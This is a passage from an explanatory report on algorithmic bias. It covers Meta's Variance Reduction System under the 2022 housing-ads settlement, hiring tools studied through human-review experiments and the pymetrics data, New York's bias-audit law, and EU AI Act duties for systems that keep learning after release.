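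Real auctions vary more than this, so the skew is rarely total. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues showed in *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019) that the skew can still be large. They ran pairs of advertisements with the same neutral targeting, so any consistent difference between the audiences had to come from the platform's choices. Facebook delivered bodybuilding advertisements to audiences that were more than 80% male, as Corpus and Koenecke (2026) recount in *Into the Unknown*. Later studies found skewed delivery of job and education advertisements too.

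Corpus and Koenecke describe two causes of skew besides predicted relevance. One is competition among advertisers. In a study by Lambrecht and Tucker, more men than women saw a gender-neutral advertisement for careers in science and technology because other advertisers' bids had made women more expensive to reach. The other is that groups may actually respond at different rates, in which case even a perfectly accurate model that maximises clicks will skew delivery. More exploration could correct a false prediction about women, but it would not make them cheaper to reach or change what they want to click on. Meta's corrector constrains who sees the advertisement, whatever the cause of the skew.

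### The 2022 settlement

The case began in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica revealed that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude African Americans from their audiences. Removing such options stops advertisers from discriminating openly, but the delivery system can still skew who sees the ads. The US housing department filed a complaint covering both targeting and delivery in August 2018, and the Justice Department took the case to court in June 2022.

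The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) resolved the case. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a penalty of $115,054, then the maximum under the Fair Housing Act. It agreed not to offer housing advertisers any targeting options related to race, sex or other protected characteristics. It also withdrew a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. The most important term required Meta to develop what became the Variance Reduction System, which had to reduce differences by sex and estimated race between the people eligible to see a housing advertisement and those who saw it.

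The government kept some leverage while Meta was building the system. If the two sides had failed to agree on numerical targets, the settlement would have lapsed and the government could have resumed its case. They agreed in January 2023, after a short extension.

Meta presented the system as part of its wider work on civil rights. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Austin (2023), the company's vice president for civil rights, wrote that Meta had developed it with the Justice Department over more than a year. In its technical announcement, Meta (2023) acknowledged that users' interests and activity could affect which groups saw an advertisement even when the advertiser could not target by sex, age or postcode. Meta thus accepted that the mechanism described in the government's complaint existed, but did not concede that it broke the law.

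### Measuring the audience and adjusting the bids

The system first computes a baseline from the eligible audience, which is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any advertisement on Meta in the past 30 days. Each person counts in proportion to the number of advertisements they saw, because people who seldom open Facebook have few chances to see anything there. If 500 eligible men saw 200 advertisements each and 500 eligible women saw 300 each, the baseline is 40% men and 60% women.

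Once enough people have seen the advertisement, the system measures each group's share of its impressions, meaning the times it appeared on a screen. It then calculates

variance = ½ Σ |eligible share − delivered share|,

where the sum runs over the two sexes or over four racial categories (Black, Hispanic, White and other). Despite its name, this is not the variance used in statistics. If the eligible split between men and women is 50/50 and the delivered split is 40/60, the variance is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. In other words, a tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men to match the baseline.

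This measure is less strict for small groups. If Black users make up 10% of the eligible audience and receive no impressions at all, with their share going to White users, the variance is also ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. An advertisement that no Black user saw could therefore pass a 10% limit but would fail a 5% one.

To reduce the variance, the system multiplies the bid for particular users, which can raise or lower it. In the example of the flat, multiplying the bids for women by anything above 1.5 would lift the total value above the rival's 0.020, so women would start to see the advertisement. Multiplying the bids for men by anything below 0.75 would also remove the difference between the sexes, but only because men would no longer see the advertisement either.

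A separate machine-learning model decides whether to raise or lower each bid. It receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of the variance, but not the user's race or sex. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if the system works, the result is the same as if it had used those characteristics directly. This is right because the system can shift an audience towards women only by finding users who are likely to be women.

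For the measurements, Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surname and postcode, much as Elzayn and colleagues did for taxpayers. It adds random noise to the racial totals so that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race from them.

Selective feedback does not affect these measurements, because Meta can see how many times it showed an advertisement to each group. Meta can therefore correct delivery while an advertisement is still running, whereas periodic audits of hiring tools examine only past decisions. But the system does not correct the predictions behind delivery. Showing an advertisement to more women should produce better data about how women respond, but whether Meta's models then improve is unknown, because the outside evaluations measured only who saw the advertisements and what that cost.

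### What the reviewer could verify

The settlement required that, by the end of 2023, Meta keep variance by sex at or below 10% for 91.7% of housing advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions. For variance by estimated race, the target was 81.0% of these advertisements. The targets started lower, at 82.6% and 72.2% in April 2023, and rose in two steps. They were slightly lower for the full set of advertisements with at least 300 impressions.

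The consulting firm Guidehouse checked Meta's compliance every four months. The table shows the share of advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions that met each limit. The figures come from Guidehouse's reports on early 2023 and on the first period under the final targets, and from its latest published report, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

| Limit on variance | Final target | Early 2023 | September to December 2023 | May to August 2024 |
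|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 91.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 84.5% | 81.6% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 81.0% | 77.2% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 61.0% | 56.7% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target in these periods, including the lower ones for early 2023, and its results improved. But about one in seven of the larger advertisements still exceeded the 10% limit for race in mid-2024.

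Guidehouse calculated these percentages itself and got the same results as Meta. This is limited confirmation, because both applied the same formula to the same totals, which Meta had supplied. Guidehouse had no data on individual users, so it tested the earlier steps, such as sampling the eligible audience and estimating race, by creating artificial data and studying how Meta's methods handled it.

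These tests found some problems. The results were sensitive to how certain Meta had to be before assigning someone to a racial group. In late 2023, a fault also made some samples of the eligible audience too small, so only about 73% of samples contained as many users as Meta had requested. Guidehouse estimated how much this could have inflated the results and found that Meta would have met the targets anyway.

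But Guidehouse could not check whether Meta had counted the impressions correctly. It ran no advertisements of its own and received no information on costs. Meta had proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid its fees, with the Justice Department's consent. The settlement did allow Guidehouse to request any further information it considered necessary, and disputes over these requests could go to the court. The review was therefore narrow partly because the targets did not include costs or the number of people reached, so Guidehouse could verify full compliance without looking at either.

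### The same advertisement with and without the system

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside. Meta applies it to advertisements that the advertiser declares as housing, employment or credit, so the researchers took advertisements for other things and ran each one twice, once declared as housing and once undeclared. They avoided real housing advertisements because leaving those undeclared would have broken Meta's rules.

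The researchers used six advertisements: one for a hair product stereotypically associated with Black women, one for golf, two for universities, one for insurance and one for a financial product. They tested each for race and for sex on three audiences, which gave 36 pairs. Each audience list contained 30,000 people from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women. Each advertisement ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people reached, so the researchers took Black voters from some parts of the state and White voters from others, then inferred race from location.

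The system reduced variance by race. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them the system brought it below 5%. There was less variance by sex to correct, since it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without the system.

Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the advertisements that ran with the system on. This makes the figures circular, because those advertisements were bound to look close to their own average. However, a separate check of how many people on the lists had matching Meta accounts supports the estimate. The estimated baseline was 42% Black, and the check gave 43%.

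The skew by race also appeared within a single day, which suggests that it came from predictions the platform had already learned from earlier advertisements, rather than from each new advertisement's own results. The experiment can't fully separate the two, because the new advertisements also drew clicks during the day.

The system lowered variance, but on average across the 36 pairs, the same budget reached 9.82% fewer people and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.02% more. The researchers ran the two copies in each pair on separate audiences so that they wouldn't bid against each other, but differences in competition between those audiences may have affected individual pairs. Outsiders can change only the label, so the results strictly measure the effect of declaring an advertisement as housing, for small campaigns in one state.

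The system seemed to do much less for jobs and credit, where Meta had introduced it voluntarily in October 2023. The hair advertisement's audience was 43–44% Black when the researchers declared it as housing and 55–60% Black when they declared it as employment or credit, not far below the 60–65% for the undeclared version. For employment and credit, variance stayed above the 10% limit that applied to most housing advertisements. This test used only one advertisement, but it suggests that the binding targets mattered, because Meta said the same system operated in all three areas.

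### Three gaps in the settlement's terms

Imana and colleagues argue that Meta could comply fully without giving more people access to housing advertisements. They first object that the targets count impressions rather than people. If 100 men each see an advertisement once and one woman sees it 100 times, the impressions are split evenly and, against an even baseline, the variance is zero. They recommend counting the people reached in each group instead.

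Every advertisement also counts equally toward the targets, however many people see it. Meta could therefore meet the 81% target for race while leaving the largest 19% of advertisements uncorrected. Imana and colleagues examined about 33,000 political advertisements, for which Meta publishes data, and found that the largest 19% received 78.9% of all impressions. If housing advertisements follow a similar pattern, Meta could comply while correcting only about a fifth of impressions.

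There is no evidence that Meta did this. In the last published report, its results were slightly better for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions than for the full set with at least 300. If Meta had neglected all but the smallest advertisements, one would expect the larger ones to have worse results. But that comparison would not reveal special treatment of campaigns with a million impressions. Guidehouse had impression counts for each advertisement, so it could have checked compliance separately for small and very large ones, as Imana and colleagues recommend.

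The most serious objection is that the settlement allows levelling down, or equalising groups by reducing access for those who had more without helping those who had less. For example, fewer white users might see an advertisement for a flat, while no more black users see it than before. In the experiments with the hair advertisement, both groups saw less of it in four of six pairs when the system was on. In a fifth pair, one group saw much less of it without a corresponding gain for the other.

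A higher cost does not by itself mean levelling down. Suppose an advertiser has $20, and an impression costs one cent for men and two cents for women. Spending everything on men buys 2,000 impressions, while dividing impressions equally buys about 667 for each sex. The total falls by a third, but women go from none to 667. It is debatable whether that gain is worth the loss to men, but a change that leaves both groups with fewer impressions is hard to defend. Imana and colleagues suggest requiring that total impressions not fall, or changing the auction so that Meta bears part of the cost.

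Another option is to stop relying on predicted relevance for this kind of advertisement. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, Ebadolahi (2025) recommends asking users which economic opportunities they want to see and acting on the answers. Imana and colleagues suggest letting users turn off relevance predictions for housing, jobs and credit. This would remove one source of skew, but reaching women would still cost more if other advertisers bid more for them.

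### Splitting the budget instead

To find out whether the extra cost was unavoidable, Imana and colleagues tried a much simpler method. They divided a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign that used Meta's system. In most of the 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in each group at a lower cost per person.

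This is good evidence that a cheaper method than Meta's was available. It is less clear that splitting would have met the settlement's targets. Imana and colleagues note that equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, and their comparison covers people reached and cost, not variance.

Housing advertisers could not use the method themselves, because Meta does not let them target by race or sex. Imana and colleagues propose that Meta split the budgets for them, since it already estimates race and manages budgets automatically. But Meta would then have to assign each user to a racial group before deciding which campaign could reach them. Under the settlement, Meta was to use estimated race only in aggregate measurements, so splitting budgets by race would require different privacy terms.

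Splitting a campaign by gender can leave some people out. Corpus and Koenecke worked with a US state agency that was using Google search advertisements to promote a website for people starting businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, but between April and November 2024 delivery consistently favoured users whom Google had labelled male. Running separate campaigns for men and women, an obvious remedy, would have excluded everyone whose gender Google could not infer, a group more likely to include poorer and non-binary people.

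In early 2025, Corpus and Koenecke tested a budget split that included these users. It reduced the skew, and it cost more than ignoring gender but less than targeting only the labelled groups. So budget-splitting may be cheaper than Meta's system, but an advertiser who wants the most impressions for the money still has a reason to ignore the skew.

### After June 27, 2026

Court oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026, the date the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) gave the court when it reported the agreement on targets. Under the settlement, Meta's duty to run the system, the reviews and the court's power to enforce the terms all lasted only until then. There is no known extension or early termination, and no known official notice that the oversight ended, so it most likely expired on schedule.

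Public reporting had stopped much earlier, although Meta had promised in December 2023 to keep posting the reports on its own site. The last known Guidehouse report is dated October 30, 2024, was updated that December, and covers advertisements up to the end of August 2024. The U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, listed nothing later as of December 2025. Five more four-month periods ended before the settlement did. Meta may have kept submitting reports to the government, but no known public report covers the last 22 months of the term.

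It is also unclear whether the system still runs. In July 2026, Austin's page still described it in the present tense, but its latest dated entry was from December 2023. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, recorded on July 9, 2026 that Meta still required advertisers to declare housing advertisements and restricted their targeting. Those rules don't show what happens during delivery, where the skew arises.

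If Meta has switched the system off, the skew has probably returned, because the system adjusted bids but did not replace the predictions that caused it. An outsider could test this by repeating the paired experiment. At $20 per advertisement, all 36 pairs would cost $1,440.

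## Hiring tools in use: do human reviewers and bias audits catch the problem?

Meta's software could adjust its results while an advertisement was running. Hiring tools usually depend on slower safeguards, such as a recruiter who checks recommendations or an auditor who measures results by group. The University of Washington cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review.

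### Reviewers who follow the advice

Human review can correct a biased tool only if the reviewers sometimes disagree with it. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this with 528 online participants and 16 occupations, eight high-status (such as nurse practitioner) and eight low-status (such as housekeeper).

For each job, participants had four minutes to choose three of five men to interview. Four of the men had equally good résumés; two were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified. Since three places can't be split evenly, anyone who avoided the unqualified man had to favour one race.

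Participants chose once without advice and three times with recommendations from a simulated AI. The neutral version recommended one man of each race. The severely biased version recommended both men of one race and neither of the other. The moderately biased version favoured either White candidates or the other group, as often as three real language models had favoured White candidates. The table shows how often the AI and the participants favoured White candidates, based on 1,526 usable scenarios.

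| Advice | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

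People showed little bias on their own, but they reproduced a hiring tool's moderate bias almost exactly. When the tool's bias was severe, they followed it about 90% of the time for high-status jobs and 85% for low-status ones.

The participants lost nothing by following the advice, because any of the four qualified men was a good choice. Each person also saw severe bias only once, and a single recommendation of two White men is weak evidence of bias. A recruiter who handles hundreds of cases is more likely to notice a pattern, but may still need figures by group to see it. The Dutch officials who reviewed unexplained selections would have needed such figures too.

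Distrusting the AI helped only in some cases. Participants who called its advice unimportant changed their choices by 4% on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49% when it went against them. Previous hiring experience made no detectable difference.

Some participants first took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure how strongly people link race with status. The university reports that taking the test first reduced bias by 13%, which refers to a greater preference for Black candidates for high-status jobs. The evidence for this is weak. The order of the tasks seemed to matter, and its effects differed between high-status and low-status jobs, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant. When participants compared White and Asian candidates, the main change was a weaker preference for Asian candidates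 for low-status jobs.

### When agreement becomes training data

Wilson and Caliskan, two of the researchers behind the experiment, warn in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (2025) that AI can change people's behaviour and that later models can learn from those changes. In hiring, this remains an inference from the experiment, because the simulated AI did not learn from anyone's choices.

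Suppose a tool recommends 60% of one group and 40% of another, equally qualified group. Recruiters interview 90% of the people it recommends and 10% of the rest, so they interview 58% of the first group and 42% of the second. If the vendor retrains the tool to predict who gets an interview, the gap in its recommendations shrinks from 20 percentage points to 16, and after five rounds of retraining it is still nearly 7. If recruiters match the tool's rates, as participants did under moderate bias, the gap doesn't shrink at all.

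Copying alone would preserve the bias without increasing it. But the vendor could also point out that recruiters agreed with the tool 90% of the time, which would look like independent confirmation. An employer could get better evidence by having recruiters judge a random sample of applications before seeing the tool's recommendations. This check would help only if the recruiters were less biased than the tool, as the participants were.

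### Measuring adverse impact

An audit can find a pattern that no reviewer would notice in individual cases. Audits usually measure the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool recommends 60 of 100 White applicants and 42 of 100 Black applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.42/0.60 = 0.70.

Under the four-fifths rule, US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a disparity that may call for investigation. This is only a rule of thumb. An employer can have a low ratio without breaking the law, and a ratio above 0.8 doesn't prove that a tool is fair.

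A small sample can produce a low ratio by chance, so investigators also test for statistical significance:

z = (difference in selection rates) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where p is the selection rate for both groups together and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. A z of at least 1.96 counts as significant. In the example, z is 2.55. With 50 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, it would be 1.80, so the test would not flag the disparity.

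When participants in the Washington experiment favoured White candidates in 90% of scenarios, each White candidate had about a 95% chance of selection and each qualified non-White candidate about 55%. The impact ratio was therefore about 0.58, well below the threshold.

### Four million applications to one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) applied these tests to 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics screened for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The models recommended about 58% of applications, and employers were unlikely to consider the rest.

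The company tried to remove bias from each model, and when it analyzed all the applications together, it found no disparities that would prompt legal scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues confirmed that finding. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from White people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The last two rates give impact ratios of 0.91 and 0.90 relative to the rate for White people.

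But US guidelines apply to each job separately, and pooling can hide disparities. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White people apply for each. The tool recommends 80 Black and 60 White applicants for the warehouse, and 30 Black and 50 White applicants for finance. Overall, it recommends 110 from each group, so the pooled ratio is 1, but the ratio for Black applicants in finance is 0.6.

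When the researchers examined positions separately, they found the following results.

| Measure | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact, among those with enough data | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Further recommendations if rates in those positions had been equal | 11,513 | 29,320 |

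The widely quoted figures of 26% and 15% are therefore shares of applications. Stanford HAI's summary and Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* both describe them as shares of applicants, but those shares were about 31% and 19%.

The true number of affected applications is probably higher, because about 60% of applicants gave no race and the study excluded positions with too little data. But the researchers had no independent measure of applicants' ability, so they could not tell whether the models had rejected people who would have done the job well. They also don't know what caused the disparities. pymetrics supplied the data under an agreement that gave it no veto over the findings. Its owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*).

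### One model, several employers

An applicant rejected by one employer using pymetrics might not get a fresh judgement from the next. Forty-two pymetrics models each served more than one employer, so someone who applied to two employers sharing a model could get the same score twice. Even when the models differed, they used the same stored game results for up to 330 days.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. If each position had independently rejected half its applicants, the figure would have been about 6%. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, compared with about 0.1% under the same assumption. The result for four applications is more reliable, because nearly 36,000 people made four and only 522 made ten.

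Bommasani and colleagues compared these results with an earlier study that sent fictitious résumés to 108 large US companies. In that study, the rate of rejection by every company was about what it would be if the companies had decided independently. The contrast suggests that relying on one vendor makes rejections more alike. This isn't proof, because the earlier study used résumés designed to be equally appealing, whereas some real applicants may be weaker candidates for many jobs.

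When pymetrics ran 939 sampled applicants through 495 models, at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But in a simulation where people applied to a plausible range of jobs, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected for every job below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

If one employer rejects someone and a second hires them, their success in the job is evidence that the rejection may have been a mistake. Employers that share a model are less likely to produce such evidence, which can help entrench the model's bias.

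### New York's audit law

In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Its Local Law 144 applies to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), employers may use such a tool only if they ensure that a bias audit was done and give the required notices.

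An independent auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these. Employers must publish a summary and renew the audit every year. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. But the law sets no minimum impact ratio and doesn't require employers to fix a tool that does badly. Other discrimination laws still apply, although Wilson and Caliskan report that the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has halted investigations into disparate impact.

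Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. The true compliance rate is unknown, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. Two companies could use the same software, and only one would need an audit because it gives the software's score more weight than any other criterion. Employers with poor results also have a reason not to publish them, so the published audits may make hiring tools look less biased than they are.

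The published audits also have problems. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined all 116 they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Just over half contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. An employer may rely on data pooled from several companies, even if little or none of that data comes from its own applicants. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's guidance also appears to merge different positions, which could hide the disparities they found at pymetrics. Some audits used artificial test data, including scores from a random number generator, which cannot show how the tool treats real people.

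For tools that give scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. Two groups could have equal shares above the median even if almost everyone in the top 10%, the only applicants an employer interviews, comes from one group.

Also, 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selected 50 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group, and another 50 applicants gave no race. If all 50 belonged to that group, its true selection rate could be anywhere from 50/150 to 100/150, or 33% to 67%. If the most-selected group had a selection rate of 55%, the audit would report an impact ratio of 0.91, but the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.61 to 1.21. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. The share fell to 28% under the more realistic assumption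 that applicants with missing data had the same demographic mix as the others.

### Weak enforcement

The city relied on complaints to find violations, but applicants often can't tell whether a tool has screened them. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

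The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. In its November alert *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale says it expects the department to enforce more aggressively in general, helped by more money and staff. That could lead more employers to publish audits, but it wouldn't change what the audits measure.

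### What a yearly audit misses

None of the tools in these studies is known to learn from its own decisions after release. The simulated AI in Washington followed fixed rates. Each pymetrics model always gave the same output for the same input, and the study describes no retraining on the results of its recommendations. A slower loop is still possible if an employer trains a new model on current staff whom an older model helped select. For the tools audited in New York, the public record doesn't show whether they learn this way, because the audits lacked the version numbers or other details needed to tell whether a tool had changed.

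If a tool does change, a yearly average can hide a growing disparity. Suppose its impact ratio for one group starts at 0.95 and falls by 0.02 each month, while the number of applicants and the other group's selection rate stay constant. By the twelfth month the ratio is 0.73, but an audit of the whole year would give 0.84. The employer can then use that audit for another year. If the trend continued, the ratio would be 0.49 by the end of that year.

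The data may also be older than the audit. Gerchick and colleagues found that some 2024 audits appeared to cover the same period as those from 2023. They could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, add that the rules allow an audit to leave out particular periods as long as it discloses the choice.

More frequent audits would reveal a falling ratio sooner, but they wouldn't show whether the tool or its applicants had changed. A vendor could find out by running every new version on the same set of past applications, much as pymetrics re-ran its models for Bommasani and colleagues. Any difference in the results would then come from the software. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits give the tool's version number, the date of its first use and the period the data cover. This would at least let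 outsiders see which version an audit had tested.

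## Legal duties for systems that keep learning after release

New York's audits measure a hiring tool once a year, even if it changes in between. The European Union's 2024 AI Act covers such changes, and its Article 15(4) mentions feedback loops. Nobody has had to comply with that article yet because lawmakers postponed it in July 2026, so its effect on real systems is unknown.

### What Article 15(4) requires

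The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the official text of the rule for high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that possibly biased outputs will influence later inputs. They must also address any remaining feedback loops with "appropriate mitigation measures".

*The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022) quotes an earlier draft that contained only the duty to address loops and described a loop as outputs "used as an input". That wording would fit a model that trains on its own answers, but not a bank, whose loan rejections only determine which repayments it sees. The final text refers to outputs "influencing" input, which covers the bank much better.

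A vendor could still argue that data for retraining are not "input", because the Act defines "input data" (what a system uses to produce an output) separately from "training data". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces both definitions. On that reading, however, the rule would hardly apply to the learning systems it was written for.

High-risk systems include AI in products that already need safety checks, such as many medical devices, and AI for a list of sensitive uses. The list includes recruitment, targeted job advertisements, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. It therefore covers résumé screeners and lending models, and probably would have covered the Dutch childcare model. Housing advertisements are not on the list. Place-based crime prediction probably isn't either, because the entries on policing concern individuals.

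The Act doesn't define "continue to learn". A model that updates itself during use clearly qualifies. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) also counts updating a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with data from its use. It would be odd to exclude a model that the vendor retrains in-house on such data and then ships, because the feedback loop would be the same. But the vendor might call the result a new version rather than a system that learns.

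### Fixed weights and a growing memory

An agent with long-term memory is a harder case, because its behaviour can change while its weights stay the same.

In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) argue that storing text in memory isn't learning, because it changes only what the model reads and not the model itself. They say rules that treat memory as learning could therefore require new certification for a system that "has not changed at all". They were criticising other documents, including government guidance from Australia and New Zealand, but a vendor could use the same argument to claim that Article 15(4) doesn't apply. The Act's definition of training data would support the vendor, since it refers to fitting a system's "learnable parameters".

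The opposing argument starts from the fact that Article 15(4) regulates systems, not models, and the memory is part of the system. The Act's definition of an AI system mentions "adaptiveness after deployment", which Nannini and colleagues read as including the accumulation of memory. Stored memories also fit the definition of input data better than retraining data do, because the agent reads them to produce its next output. The purpose of the rule also supports this argument, since the language models in the hiring game sorted people by group after seeing their own results, even though their weights never changed.

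Still, Nannini and colleagues distinguish planned behaviour from drift rather than simply classifying memory as continuous learning. They regard an agent's use of stored text as planned if the provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) foresaw, tested and documented it. They call it drift if memory gradually changes what the agent does in ways nobody assessed. EU guidance on changes to software assumes separate updates, but drift has no obvious moment of change. Nannini and colleagues recommend saving versions of the agent's memory, tools and rules at set intervals so that the provider can detect a change. In their view, a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot lawfully go on the EU market.

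The argument for coverage is stronger, mainly because only the model has stayed the same while the rest of the system has changed, but the question remains open. Nannini and colleagues found that the EU's AI Office had issued no specific guidance on agents by early 2026. Some engineers already assume that the rules apply. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes credit agents that change only through their harness, the software around the model, and matches this design to the Act's rules for systems that continue to learn.

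A hiring agent outside the rule on systems that keep learning after release would still have to perform consistently throughout its lifetime, keep logs and be monitored. But its provider would have no explicit duty to prevent feedback loops.

### A screening tool that retrains every month

Suppose a vendor sells a tool that ranks job applicants and retrains it each month on interview results. Before release, the vendor must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the tool meets the Act's requirements. For recruitment tools, the vendor does this without an outside assessor.

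The assessment covers the data. Article 10 requires data sets to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and providers must look for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence later inputs. If an employer receives 1,000 applications a month and interviews only the tool's top 100, the tool learns nothing about the other 900. The vendor could ask the employer to interview ten more people each month, chosen at random from those 900, which would add 120 outcomes a year for applicants the tool had not selected. The Act doesn't mention random checks, but they would be a good way to meet Article 15(4).

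The provider also has to plan the retraining. Under Article 43(4), a change that affects compliance is a "substantial modification" and requires a new assessment, unless the provider described it in the original assessment and documentation.

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with an Italian bank to turn these duties into questions for developers. For a system that teaches itself, they ask which data it may use, how often it may update, how much its parameters may change and how low its accuracy and fairness may fall. They also ask what would trigger an automatic return to an earlier version.

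Suppose that, under its plan, the vendor runs every new version on the same 10,000 past applications, 2,000 of them from an ethnic minority, and keeps the old version if the impact ratio falls below 0.80. At release, the tool picks 180 minority applicants and 820 others, which gives a ratio of 0.88. In the fifth month, the retrained version picks 160 and 840, which gives a ratio of 0.76, so the vendor keeps the old version.

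The vendor chose the 0.80 itself, since the Act sets no minimum. If a plan only required each version's ratio to be no more than 0.03 below the previous version's, the ratio could drop from 0.88 to 0.52 in a year. Nannini and colleagues recommend comparing an agent's behaviour with what the provider originally assessed, which would reveal such a drop.

Once the tool is in use, Article 14 requires that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, and override it. The University of Washington experiment showed that people who can overrule a biased tool often follow it anyway. When they do overrule it, the tool can learn from the result. Punzi and colleagues ask whether the tool logs overrides and whether later updates take them into account.

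Finally, Article 72 requires the vendor to keep monitoring the tool. The vendor will need the employer's help, because the employer knows how the interviews went. If monitoring reveals unlawful discrimination, the vendor may have to report it, since the Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Monitoring can show that the tool picks fewer minority applicants, but not whether the applicants the tool rejected would have done well, unless the employer keeps the ten interviews chosen by lot.

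### Sensitive data for finding bias

To calculate that impact ratio, the vendor needs to know which applicants belong to the minority. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, moved the exception for bias checks into a new Article 4a and widened it.

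Providers of high-risk systems may use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must restrict access to the data, may not pass it on, and must record why they needed it. The Omnibus extends this permission to employers and others who use high-risk systems, and to the providers and users of other AI. It again singles out cases where outputs influence later inputs, but it does not require these newly included groups to check for bias. The European Commission had proposed a looser test of necessity, and lawmakers restored the strict one, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary.

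The vendor must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. This condition is a problem for a tool that keeps learning, because a feedback loop can bring a bias back, so the vendor needs to repeat the test after every update. If it has deleted the ethnic data attached to its 10,000 past applications, it can no longer run the same test. The vendor could argue that correction isn't complete while the tool continues to learn, but that isn't stated in Article 4a.

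### Postponed duties and unfinished standards

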